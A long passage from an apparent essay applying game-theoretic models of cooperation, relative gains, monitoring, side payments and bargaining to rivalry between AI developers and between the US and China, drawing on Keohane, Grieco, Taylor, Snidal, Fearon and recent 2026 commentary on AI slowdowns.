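Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, argued that international regimes can help governments in roughly this way. Regimes are the sets of principles, rules and procedures that governments accept in an area such as trade or money. They cannot command states, and any sanctions have to come from their members and are often weak. Keohane noted that members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade regime of the time, had used its provisions for retaliation only once, and ineffectively.

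He thought a regime's most important function was to supply information. He compared the problem to the market for used cars, where a buyer who fears getting a bad car may refuse to buy even a good one. In the same way, a government that cannot judge another's reliability may refuse an agreement that would benefit both. A regime's rules give governments a standard for judging one another's conduct, and its secretariat can provide all members with the same unbiased information. Regular contact between officials also helps each government predict what the others will do. These arrangements make a reputation for keeping promises more valuable, which gives even a selfish government a reason to comply. But reputation has this effect only if governments monitor one another's behaviour.

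A similar body for A and B might keep a dated, confidential record of every fault that each developer finds. It could tell A whether B really had nothing to report, though it could not fine B for withholding. This would make false alarms and missed breaches rarer, and might shorten the detection lag. B would have to let the body see its records.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give a reason why B might refuse. States often explain their reluctance to limit arms by the danger of secret cheating, but a state could remove that danger by giving the other side enough access to check. However, inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to make one side's arming visible enough to deter cheating without giving the other side too large a military advantage, and sometimes no level of access does both.

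In one model, a state may arm in secret, and another state may respond with war or an arms race. Without monitoring, an agreement is possible only if the reward for complying, multiplied by the chance of losing it after cheating, is at least as large as the expected gain from cheating. The first state can raise that chance by allowing monitoring, which makes its arming easier to detect. But monitoring may also weaken its position if the agreement fails, and may give the monitoring state a reason to break the agreement itself.

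The running example shows how this could happen. At δ = 0.75, both developers are willing to share because δ* is 0.5. Suppose A's inspectors learn so much about B's systems that A would get 2.5 a round, instead of 1, if the exchange collapsed. A's δ* rises to 2/(5 − 2.5), or 0.8, which is above δ, so A now does better by breaking the agreement. If B foresees this, it will keep the inspectors out even if it has nothing to hide.

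Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in three arms rivalries that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq obstructed weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered arms that each superpower could monitor without entering the other's territory.

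These cases are consistent with Keohane, since the successful agreements also depended on good information. But they suggest that the most useful information shows whether a party is complying and reveals little else. For AI developers, this probably favours counting chips or measuring data centres' electricity use over reading a rival's code, because inspectors who read the code would also learn any good ideas in it.

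### The shrinking time to respond

Even if both sides accept inspections, they may need more inspection as the agreement goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies an agreement between two countries to stop making their AI systems more capable for 36 months while continuing safety research. One country is six months behind the other. Both keep adding compute, doubling it every six months.

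If the follower secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the waiting leader. This is longer than its six-month lag because it makes most of its early progress by absorbing the leader's methods, and has less left to absorb as it gets closer. After a year, the gap in capability is the same, but the follower has four times as much compute and needs only 8.6 months. After two years, it needs 5.7 months. An alarm that sounds ten months after a breach begins would therefore come in time for a breach at the start of the pause, but too late for one a year later.

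Gan then calculates how much monitoring would deter such a breach. In the notation used so far, the payoffs are T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0.6. Monitoring discovers a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month, so the programme stays hidden through a response window of w months with probability e^(−mw). If the other country discovers it in time, that country restarts its own development and both get P. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

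e^(−mw) × (T − P) ≤ R − P,

which means that m must be at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or about 0.383/w. The shorter the window, the more monitoring the countries need. But monitoring costs each of them 27m, and neither will pay more than R − P, or 1.5, which is all it gains from the agreement. That limits m to about 0.056. The two limits meet when the window is 6.89 months long, and the follower's window shrinks to that length in month 18.9. By month 24 the countries could still deter a breach, but after paying for the monitoring each would be left with 0.7, less than the 1 it would get from racing.

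Changing one assumption at a time gives very different dates.

| Case | Shortest catch-up time at which cooperation is possible (months) | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Both do the same, verified safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | never possible |
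| Follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.89 | never possible |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, which raises R and makes cheating less tempting. Unlike the other dates, the one for cheaper monitoring, month 31.8, marks when the model stops applying, not when cooperation fails. Only 4.2 months of the pause remain then, which is also how long the follower would need to catch up, so the leader will restart on schedule before any later breach can succeed. In the last row, the follower needs only 4.4 months to catch up even at the start, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example.

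Deterrence in this model also leaves a large risk that a breach would succeed. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating would have only a 32% chance of catching a breach in time. That is enough to deter a country that weighs its expected gains as the model assumes. To limit the chance of a successful breach to 10%, the leader would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

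Many of the inputs are assumptions. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. Gan also assumes the rate of compute growth and fixes the leader's own window for a secret advance at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the last month of cooperation may be 12.4 instead of 18.9. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also assumes that monitoring never produces a false finding and that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. In the simulation, however, a leader that waited out the whole pause would be overtaken but still reach the most advanced level of AI first.

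The assumed risks also matter. The main example assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40% if both race, while the simulation behind the model gives 2.3% and 80%. With the simulation's figures, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breach. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

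The dates are therefore not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The shrinking window is a more robust result because it follows from compute growing while capability stands still. Freezing the follower's compute as well would remove this cause but add something else to verify. Gan's calculation covers only one round of decisions, so it leaves out the value of future cooperation. He suggests that repeated renewal could make agreement easier, while false findings of a breach could make it harder.

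## How a concern for relative gains changes the game

If A withholds a repair while B shares, A's payoff rises from 3 to 5 and B's falls from 3 to 0. The calculations so far left out B's loss because each developer cared only about its own points. If A also cares how its points compare with B's, that loss is a second reason to withhold.

### Grieco's formula and Taylor's games of difference

The political scientist Joseph Grieco brought this concern into the Prisoner's Dilemma as part of an attack on scholars such as Axelrod and Keohane, who had argued that states can often cooperate under anarchy. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, objected that they had misunderstood the realist view of anarchy, and so underestimated how much it discourages cooperation. They had assumed that a state looks only at its own returns. In his amended game, a state's utility (how much it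 values an outcome) also depends on what its partner gets. A set of study notes, Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, gives the formula as

U = V − k(W − V).

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is a positive number that measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. If k is 1, a point of difference matters as much as a point of payoff. Getting 5 while its partner gets 0 is then worth 10 to the state, and getting 0 while its partner gets 5 is worth −5. Mutual sharing and mutual withholding are still worth 3 and 1, because they leave no gap.

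Since k has no upper limit, its size makes it hard to tell how close a state is to caring only about its position, so it helps to rewrite the formula. Multiplying out gives (1 + k)V − kW. Dividing by 1 + k, which changes no choices, gives V − wW, where w = k/(1 + k). The weight w runs from 0, for a developer that cares only about its own payoff, to 1, for one that cares only about the difference. When k is 1, w is 0.5, and when k is 3, w is 0.75.

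This second form is older. *The Possibility of Cooperation* (Taylor, 1987), a revision of a 1976 book, defines a "Game of Difference" in which each player maximises a weighted average of its own payoff and its lead over the other. If V is the player's own payoff, W is the other's, and w is the weight on the lead, the average is (1 − w)V + w(V − W), which simplifies to V − wW. Grieco cites the 1976 edition on payoffs and utility functions. Taylor was mainly interested in Hobbes, whom he read as saying that people mostly want superiority over one another, but Taylor feared that the same motive was particularly important between states.

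In both forms, A has to know B's payoffs and measure them in the same units as its own to work out the gap, which Taylor admits is a strong assumption for some applications. The ordinary game needs no common scale, and doubling all of B's payoffs would change nothing. Two AI companies could perhaps compare revenue or computing capacity, but it is much less clear what a gap of 2 points would mean for two states that want different things from AI.

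### Two equal rivals

In the running example, a weight of w changes the payoffs to T = 5, R = 3(1 − w), P = 1 − w and S = −5w. The order is still T > R > P > S for any w below 1, so the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. Taylor proves this for every Prisoner's Dilemma of this symmetric kind, and calls the new game "more severe" because the gain from exploiting a cooperator is larger. Here that gain rises from 2 to 2 + 3w. Putting the new payoffs into the grim-trigger formula gives

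δ* = (2 + 3w)/(4 + w).

| w | k | δ* | Average length of a game at δ* (rounds) | Trust threshold at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 2.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.78 | 4.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.89 | 9.5 | 0.94 |
| 1 | no finite value | 1 | endless | no level of trust is enough |

Cooperation between equals is therefore possible at any weight below 1 if both are patient enough. In Grieco's form, mutual sharing is still worth 2 points a round more than mutual withholding, because neither outcome involves a gap. The concern for position changes only A's gain from the single round of exploitation, which rises from 2 points to 2 + 5k. Enough future rounds at 2 points each will outweigh that gain, however large k is.

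At w = 1, a developer cares only about the difference in gains. It gets 0 from both mutual sharing and mutual withholding, so ending the exchange involves no loss that could outweigh the gain from withholding first. The game is then zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. Taylor calls this a Pure Difference Game. Grieco's formula only approaches this case, because k is always finite. Under the formula, cooperation can still be impossible if the exchange benefits one side more, because a gap then opens even when both keep their word, and a large enough k turns the game into Deadlock.

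Even where cooperation is possible, it may be unlikely at the higher weights. With k = 3, two developers with δ = 0.9 could in theory sustain the exchange, but A would have to be 94% sure that B was a conditional cooperator for sharing first to be worthwhile. Developers playing tit for tat also need to be more patient. To deter a single breach, δ must now be at least (2 + 3w)/(3 + 2w), which is 0.88 at w = 0.5, compared with 0.67 at w = 0.

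A concern for relative gains also makes late and missed detection matter more. At δ = 0.9, developers with no concern for position can sustain cooperation even if they take six rounds to respond to a breach. If k is 1, they must respond within two. If they respond at once but miss some breaches, they need to detect 11% of them when they have no concern for position and 39% when k is 1. A monitoring system that is good enough for two developers who don't care about position could therefore be too weak for two who do, even if the payoffs are the same.

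Rivals who cannot sustain full cooperation may still be able to take turns, with one sharing and the other withholding each year, so that the gaps cancel out over time. The developer whose turn it is to share will do so if δ is at least (1 + 4w)/(4 + w), which is 0.67 at w = 0.5. With w = 0.5 and δ = 0.7, the two can therefore take turns but can't both share every year.

All these results depend on counting the gap afresh each round. Suppose instead that leads last. If A cheats once, it is 5 points ahead that year and stays 5 ahead in every later year, when both withhold. In Grieco's form, cheating then adds 5k to A's utility every year, so A will keep sharing only if δ is at least (2 + 5k)/4. Once k reaches 0.4 (a w of about 0.29), no δ below 1 is high enough. A moderate concern for position can therefore rule out cooperation between equals, but only if an advantage gained in one round carries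 over into later ones. In a fast-moving technology, a lasting lead seems at least as realistic as starting level every year.

### When only falling behind hurts

Grieco describes states as "defensive positionalists", which want above all to prevent others from gaining on them, but his formula does not quite fit this description. When a state is ahead, W − V is negative, so subtracting k times this difference adds to its utility. A one-point lead therefore raises a state's utility by exactly as much as a one-point deficit lowers it.

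A more faithful version would count the gap only when the state is behind:

U = V − k × max(W − V, 0).

With k = 1, the payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −5. Only S has changed, and the formula for δ* doesn't include S, so δ* stays at 0.5. A defensive developer is therefore no more tempted to cheat than one that cares only about its own points. But if it shares while its rival withholds, it now gets 6 points less than if it had also withheld, rather than 1 point less. At δ = 0.75, this raises the trust threshold from 0.2 to 0.6.

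The next table compares the two versions at k = 1. The last row shows what happens if both sides use tit for tat and a single misunderstanding sets off alternating retaliation, in a game where steady sharing is worth 3.

| | No concern for position | Gaps count both ways | Only falling behind counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest δ for grim trigger | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Lowest δ for tit for tat to deter a breach | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
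| Lowest δ for taking turns | 0.25 | 0.67 | never possible |
| Trust threshold at δ = 0.75 | 0.20 | no level of trust is enough | 0.60 |
| Average payoff while retaliating in turn | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

If developers care about getting ahead as well as about falling behind, each is tempted to break the agreement, and they need to expect to deal with each other for longer or have less to gain from a breach. If they care only about falling behind, each would willingly keep the agreement once it was working, but both are afraid to go first.

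Starting with a small exchange makes a defensive developer more willing to cooperate. If the first year's exchange is a quarter the size of later ones, with all four payoffs reduced in proportion, the developer's trust threshold at δ = 0.75 falls from 0.6 to about 0.21, close to what it would be with no concern for position. This assumes that a rival who plans to withhold does so from the beginning; a cleverer one would share the first small finding to look honest. Starting small does not help two developers who also enjoy being ahead, because at δ = 0.75 each would still cheat once the exchange reached full size.

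In the defensive version, tit for tat deters cheating at a lower δ than before, because a developer that cheats once and then returns to sharing has to spend a round behind while the other retaliates. But for the same reason, a feud between two defensive developers is very damaging. Each alternates between 5 and −5, averaging 0, which is less than the 1 it would get if both withheld forever. False alarms are therefore more dangerous for defensive rivals than for the other kind, whose losses when behind are balanced by their pleasure in being ahead.

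Taking turns produces the same alternation, so it fails too. How much this matters depends on the length of a round. Two developers that compared their positions every two years, after each had taken a turn, would see no gap.

### Relative gains in a Stag Hunt and in Chicken

So far both developers have started in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors, but argues that they are "much less consequential" when the original game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, and that they matter even less when there are more than two competitors. He also thinks relative gains are an important reason to treat anarchy as a Prisoner's Dilemma, so his argument allows for other games to turn into one.

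For example, the Stag Hunt from the opening section has T = 3, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. With a weight of w on the rival's payoff, T stays at 3 and R falls to 4(1 − w), so T is greater than R once w exceeds 0.25. Each developer then prefers to withhold even if it is certain the other will share, and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

When w is below 0.25, the concern for position still makes sharing riskier. In a single play, A must be at least (2 + w)/(3 − 3w) confident that B will share for sharing to be worthwhile. This threshold is two thirds when w is 0, about 92% when w is 0.2, and complete certainty when w is 0.25. Above 0.25, even certainty is not enough in a single play, and cooperation requires repetition with a δ of at least (4w − 1)/(1 + 2w).

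| w | If the original game is the Stag Hunt | If the original game is the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% confidence, no repetition needed | δ of at least 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 92% confidence, no repetition needed | δ of at least 0.62 |
| 0.5 | δ of at least 0.50 | δ of at least 0.78 |
| 0.75 | δ of at least 0.80 | δ of at least 0.89 |

The table partly supports Snidal. At w = 0.5, the developers from the Stag Hunt need only as much patience as those from the Prisoner's Dilemma needed with no concern for position. But "much less consequential" seems too strong for this example. With a fairly small weight on relative gains, the Stag Hunt developers, who could otherwise cooperate through trust alone, also need a threat. At high weights, it makes little difference which game the developers started with.

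A purely defensive concern never has this effect on the Stag Hunt. It lowers S but doesn't change T or R, so each developer still prefers to share with a partner that shares. The developer just needs to be more confident that its partner will share, 83% instead of 67% if k is 1.

Chicken, by contrast, can become a Prisoner's Dilemma if the desire for superiority is strong enough, as Taylor shows. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 0 and 1), this happens once w exceeds 0.2, whether or not the concern is defensive. The game changes because giving way to a rival that doesn't, which used to be better than mutual defection, now leaves a developer too far behind to be worth it. Two developers that would each have given away their repair to avoid an accident might then both withhold theirs and accept the risk.

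### Simulations, experiments and a model of joint work

Axelrod's tournaments assumed that players cared only about their own scores. Busch and Reinhardt (1993), in *Nice Strategies in a World of Relative Gains*, ran a computer tournament with an amended Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether his findings hold when players also care about how their scores compare with others'. (A "nice" strategy, in Axelrod's terms, never defects first.) They varied Axelrod's payoffs and mix of strategies, and found that cooperation could emerge even when players cared strongly about relative gains, provided that enough of the strategies were retaliatory. They concluded that realists had overstated their case.

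Retaliation matters more when developers care about relative gains. Suppose δ is 0.9 and A meets a partner drawn at random from a population in which some use grim trigger and the rest share unconditionally. If A cares only about its own points, sharing is better for it than always withholding when at least 56% of the population would retaliate. If k is 1 and A counts both leads and deficits, the figure rises to 86%, because A now values its lead over an unconditional sharer in every round as well as the extra points.

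So the tournament is good evidence against the claim that relative gains make cooperation impossible. It is weaker evidence of how likely cooperation is among real states, since Busch and Reinhardt chose the population of players and no one knows how retaliatory real states are. The simulation also can't show how large k is for any real actor.

Experiments with people suggest that w is sometimes well above zero. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, Scodel, Minas and their co-authors had subjects play a series of simple two-player games. The subjects often behaved as if they cared more about relative payoffs than absolute ones. Such a motive could lead people to defect even in a game where cooperating earns them more whatever the other side does. If R = 4, T = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, defecting always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and the other player's by 3, so anyone whose w is above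 one third will defect.

These results come from individuals playing for small stakes, and people may defect in a dull experiment because they are bored or curious. Taylor was sceptical of experiments on repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for related reasons. He thought the payoffs were generally too small to elicit rational behaviour, and the games too short for discounting to matter as it does in the real world. Later experimenters partly addressed the problem of short games by ending them at random. The problem of small payoffs is harder to solve, and it is especially serious here because beating one's partner may be the most interesting part of a game played for pennies. A company's board has more to lose by giving up real revenue just to deny some to a competitor.

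*Cooperation under Comparison* (Stark and Kosiorowski, 2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, identifies a different source of the problem. In its model, two individuals can earn more together than separately, and only the one who earns less suffers from the gap, as in the defensive version above. Unusually, they compare themselves only if they cooperate, so cooperation can create envy that neither would feel working alone.

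In the main example, one person would earn 6 points working alone and the other would earn 12. Each point of difference between their earnings lowers the utility of the one who is behind by half a point. Suppose they would earn 19 together, one point more than their separate total. If they split the extra point equally, they get 6.5 and 12.5, but the gap of 6 lowers the first person's utility by 3, to 3.5, which is worse than the 6 from working alone. Even if the second person gives up the entire extra point, the first gets 7 with a gap of 5, for a utility of 4.5. So no division is acceptable to both, although both could have more money.

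If they would earn 22 together, a split of 9 and 13 is acceptable to both. The first person then has a utility of 7 and the second 13, so each is better off by 1. Splitting the gain equally would give them 8 and 14, which would lower the first person's utility from 6 to 5. Splitting the total equally would give each of them 11, but the second person was already earning 12. Stark and Kosiorowski propose as a general rule that the two should gain equally in utility instead of in money. They show that such a split is possible only if the joint income is large enough, which in this example means at least 20.

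The model includes neither a temptation to cheat nor later rounds, so it describes whether two parties would sign a bargain, not whether they would keep it. Its most striking result also depends on the assumption that the parties start comparing their incomes only when they cooperate. If the first person already minded earning 6 while the second earned 12, working alone would give the first person a utility of 3, and the equal split of the joint income of 19, worth 3.5, would be an improvement. The assumption may suit two firms in separate markets whose investors start to compare them once they form a joint venture. It suits frontier AI developers much less well, since they watch each other closely whether or not they cooperate.

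## When cooperation benefits one side more

In most of the examples so far, A and B gained equally by keeping their word, and the danger was that one of them would cheat. Now suppose A is the larger company and can use each repair in more products, so mutual sharing is worth 4 points a year to A and 2 to B. Mutual withholding is still worth 1 to each. Suppose also that a court can now force both to share once they sign an agreement. If each counts only its own points, both will sign.

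B may refuse the agreement if it also cares about the gap. Under Grieco's formula, which subtracts k times the rival's lead from a developer's own payoff, the agreement is worth 2 − 2k to B. If k is above 0.5, that is less than the 1 point B gets without an agreement. Patience does not help, because B compares 2 − 2k with 1 every year, and a higher δ multiplies both totals by the same amount. Whether B would enjoy being ahead also makes no difference, because B is always behind under this agreement.

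Unequal gains are therefore a separate problem from cheating. Courts, inspections and threats of retaliation can convince B that A will keep the bargain, but B may still not want a bargain that benefits A more.

### Evening out the gains

A can remedy this by paying B. A payment of t points narrows the gap by 2t, because A loses what B gains. At k = 1, the agreement is then worth 2 + t − (2 − 2t), or 3t, to B, so a payment of one third of a point makes B willing to sign. A keeps about 3.67 points and B has 2.33. Including its lead over B, A values this outcome at 5, compared with 1 for no agreement. A higher k requires a larger payment, but never more than 1 point, because that payment leaves both with 3.

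Without a court, a payment of a third of a point is too small. It makes the agreement worth exactly as much to B as no agreement, so B would lose nothing if cheating ended it. Suppose a developer that cheats on a sharing partner still gets 5 points and leaves its partner with 0, and that A pays only after seeing that B has shared. At k = 1 and δ = 0.9, A then has to pay about 0.63 points for B to keep sharing. If δ is below 0.78, no payment will keep both sides from cheating.

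A must also keep paying. At δ = 0.9 it will, because if it skipped one payment it would lose B's future findings. But if A paid for ten years in advance, B could take the money and stop sharing, so the payments have to be spread out. Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, studied repeated games with such payments and looked for equilibria that would survive renegotiation, meaning that the players would never both prefer to abandon a punishment and return to better terms. Grim trigger fails this test, since after a breach both sides would gain by resuming cooperation. Baliga and Evans showed that such equilibria exist if the players have enough wealth in each period and a high enough discount factor.

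Governments sometimes pay each other in this way. In 2008 the World Trade Organization ruled that American cotton subsidies unfairly harmed Brazilian exporters. The United States kept the subsidies and agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year. Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay use this case in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics* to introduce a model in which one state offers another a policy and a payment together. Without payments, the policy depends on how well the second state would do by walking away, and it usually does not produce the largest joint gain. With payments, the states choose the policy that does, and their relative power affects only who pays whom and how much.

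The model assumes that both sides carry out whatever they accept and neither cares about the gap between their gains. Even then, payments sometimes fail to secure agreement. If the state making the offer doesn't know how well the other would do alone, its best offer may be one the other refuses, and in some cases allowing payments makes agreement less likely. Payments can also fail when one side expects to grow much stronger, because it would have to compensate its partner now for what the partner will lose later. Kennard and colleagues show that the necessary payment may be more than that side can afford.

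Linking a second issue can replace a payment. Suppose A and B could also share compute, which would be worth 4 to B and 2 to A. At k = 1, B refuses the first exchange on its own, and A refuses the compute exchange on its own. Together, the two exchanges give each developer 6 points, compared with 2 if neither takes place, and leave no gap between the developers. But if A could drop the compute exchange and keep the other, B would be left with the exchange it refuses on its own, so both must treat a breach of either exchange as a breach of both.

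A and B could also take turns getting the better terms, with A gaining 4 and B gaining 2 one year and the reverse the next. If k is 1 and they compare gains every year, each must accept a year worth 0 to get one worth 6. A developer is most tempted to cheat at the start of a poor year, and preventing that requires a δ of at least 0.81, slightly more than the 0.78 needed if they split the gains equally every year. Taking turns also fails if A's good year gives it a lasting advantage, because A may no longer need B when B's turn comes.

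Finally, the agreement itself can favour the weaker side, for example by requiring A to hand over two findings for each of B's. Nobody then has to rely on a separate promise of payment. A would get less than it might have won by hard bargaining, but it has some reason to accept this, because a larger share gives B more reason to cooperate. Even if B doesn't care about the gap, it needs a δ of 0.75 to keep an agreement that gives it 2 points, and only 0.5 if the agreement gives it 3.

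### Bargaining over the terms

If several agreements would be better than none, A and B still have to settle on one. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argued that scholars such as Axelrod and Oye, who had asked whether a given problem was a Prisoner's Dilemma or some other game, had neglected this step. He thought that nearly all problems of international cooperation have the same two stages, in which states first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then have to keep it.

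He argues that a treaty can be written in many ways, which the parties rank differently. Each can hold out for its preferred version, but goes without an agreement in the meantime. Once they agree, they are in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a longer future makes cheating less attractive. If they expect any agreement to break down at that stage, they have no reason to bargain seriously. But if they expect an agreement to last, its terms matter for a long time, so better terms are worth waiting for. A patient state also loses less by waiting. A long future can therefore delay an agreement even though it makes the agreement easier to enforce.

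To see the size of the effect in the running example, suppose only two agreements are possible, one giving A 4 and B 2 and the other the reverse, and each developer cares only about its own points. A developer that holds out loses 1 point a year, the difference between the worse agreement and none. If its rival gives in, it gains 2 points a year from then on, worth 2/r in total, where r is the yearly discount rate (δ = e^(−r)). In the equilibria Fearon studies, each side gives in at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between giving in now and waiting a little longer. That rate is r/2 a year for each developer, or r for the two together, so the average wait for an agreement is 1/r years.

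| δ (one year) | Is either agreement enforceable? | Average wait for an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | no | no reason to bargain |
| 0.75 | just | 3.5 years |
| 0.90 | yes | 9.5 years |
| 0.95 | yes | 19.5 years |

These waits assume that neither side is expected to give in at the outset. In other equilibria one side may give in immediately, and the average wait is shorter. Delay is also short if the loss from having no agreement is large compared with the difference between the two sets of terms. In one of Fearon's examples, with a discount rate of 10%, the better agreement is worth only about 20% more than the worse one, and the states settle within a year about 63% of the time.

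Fearon's main case is the arms competition of the early Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both expected to deal with each other for decades, so the usual theory predicts that they would have improved verification and moved towards cooperation. Instead they kept building weapons. In the 1950s this was partly because the Soviets refused inspections, but Fearon thinks disagreement over the terms of an agreement mattered more. In a memo of June 1955, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. When satellites could later count missiles from space, the two sides still argued over which missiles to include and what relative levels to allow.

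Dulles's memo is good evidence that he expected to gain by waiting, but weaker evidence that he would have signed any agreement the Soviets could have accepted. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred the arms race to any feasible agreement, which would make this a case of Deadlock. Fearon replies that Evangelista looked only at the arms talks, and that in the wider contest Dulles and President Eisenhower thought the race was worth enduring for a better settlement later.

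Fearon also separates hard bargaining from the relative-gains problem. He argues that relative gains block an agreement only if a state can't promise not to use its gains to extract more from its partner later, and the two can't divide the gains in a way that preserves their relative power. The second condition is hard to meet, as the payment of one third of a point shows. If a small payment would satisfy B but A doesn't make it, Fearon suggests that the obstacle may be a dispute over terms. He doubts that Grieco's study of trade talks between the United States and the European Community found anything more than hard bargaining. Grieco replied that states do receive unequal gains in practice, and that it is implausible to expect them to routinely bargain the problem away.

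Fearon's model is weakest in assuming that only two agreements are possible, as he acknowledges. A and B could toss a coin on the first day, or adopt terms that give each 3. In standard models, bargainers who can propose any division and know each other's position typically agree at once, whatever the discount rate. Delay can return if each is unsure how badly the other needs an agreement, because holding out is then a way to show strength. But under such uncertainty, some models predict longer delays as the parties become more patient, while others predict almost no delay.

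A longer delay also doesn't necessarily mean a greater loss for the parties. In the running example, A and B each average 2 points a year whether δ is 0.75, 0.90 or 0.95, because a more patient developer minds the wait less. They lose half the gains from an immediate agreement whether they wait three years or nineteen. The extra years matter more to outsiders, and to everyone if the dispute creates a shared danger that the payoffs leave out.

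The evidence for the effect of patience is only suggestive. Fearon could not measure governments' discount rates, so he compared disputes by how long the parties expected an agreement to last. Border disputes and civil wars often drag on, while governments quickly settle short-term deals such as joint action to support a currency. But borders and control of a state are also harder to divide than money, which may explain some of the difference. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley designed an experiment to test another way a long future can do harm. In the underlying model, two sides repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changes. When future rounds are more likely, it is harder for the side that is growing stronger to promise restraint, so the outcome is less efficient.

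### A leader and a follower discuss a freeze

Suppose A and B now discuss stopping development of more capable systems, and A is six months ahead. One proposal is an equal pause, in which both stop today for a year. A will still be six months ahead when the pause ends, although B may need less time to catch up if both kept adding compute. Another proposal is an equal ceiling, in which each may develop only up to a certain level. If the ceiling is six months above A's present level and both advance at the same speed, A stops after six months and B draws level after twelve.

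Both proposals treat the two developers equally, but in different respects. A prefers the pause because it would keep A ahead, even if the agreement collapsed. B prefers the ceiling because the pause would keep B in second place. The ceiling also requires A to stop first and wait six months before B has to give anything up, with only B's promise that it will stop at the ceiling too.

If the pause gives A 4 and B 2, the ceiling gives A 2 and B 4, and racing gives each 1, the developers face the choice between two agreements in Fearon's model. With no concern for relative position, either developer would eventually accept the other's proposal, but each has reason to hold out for its own. Once k exceeds 0.5, each prefers racing to the other's proposal and will not accept it however long the other waits. A compromise could still work for both. If B stopped three months after A and they resumed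 together, the lead would be three months. A freeze is easier to divide than Fearon's two agreements, provided both sides accept the same measure of capability. They may not, since a developer that leads on one measure can trail on another.

How a pause affects relative gains depends on what would have happened without it. If B would otherwise have closed the gap to three months, B loses three months relative to A under an equal pause. If A would have extended its lead to nine months, the same pause keeps B from falling further behind. Leader and follower can therefore both think that a pause favours the other, if each expects to gain on the other without one.

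The public US-Chinese dispute in September 2026 followed similar lines, although it was mostly about access to chips. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* had urged the United States and its allies to protect their lead in compute and avoid helping China's Communist Party catch up. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, then published an essay calling for AI developers to slow down. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he also asked Washington in that essay not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China. He urged the United States to seek international limits with Beijing as well, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*. A slowdown combined with tighter controls on the follower is better for the leader than an equal pause, because it could widen the lead.

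Chinese state media attacked the proposal on these grounds. According to *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* in The Straits Times, a China Daily editorial called it an attempt to preserve American dominance and compared it to a club that had written its rules before announcing the guest list. Some American officials feared the opposite outcome. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, cites House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China.

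We cannot tell from these statements how much either side cares about relative gains, because a government that only wanted better terms would make the same complaints. The two sides may find it easier to agree on issues that do not affect who leads. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* describes a later forum in Hong Kong where senior Chinese AI figures rejected a slowdown but saw room to work with the United States on reporting AI accidents. One of them, Gong Ke, said the two countries should begin by agreeing on what counts as an accident and which accidents they must report.

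## Whether relative gains are a taste or a response to danger

A developer that rejects a freeze because the freeze would keep it in second place may dislike being second, or it may not care about rank but fear what the leader could do to it later. Grieco's formula, which puts a weight of k on the rival's lead, fits both explanations, but they call for different remedies. A developer with a taste for being ahead will not sign until that taste changes or someone compensates it. If the developer fears what the leader could do, the parties can reduce that danger without changing what anyone wants.

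### How Waltz and Grieco explain the concern

Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of the modern form of realism, explains the behaviour of states by their situation more than by their character. Because each state has to look after itself, competition pushes states with very different governments to behave similarly. The same situation makes states fear that a partner will gain more than they do, and a state with a reliable protector would have much less reason to fear this.

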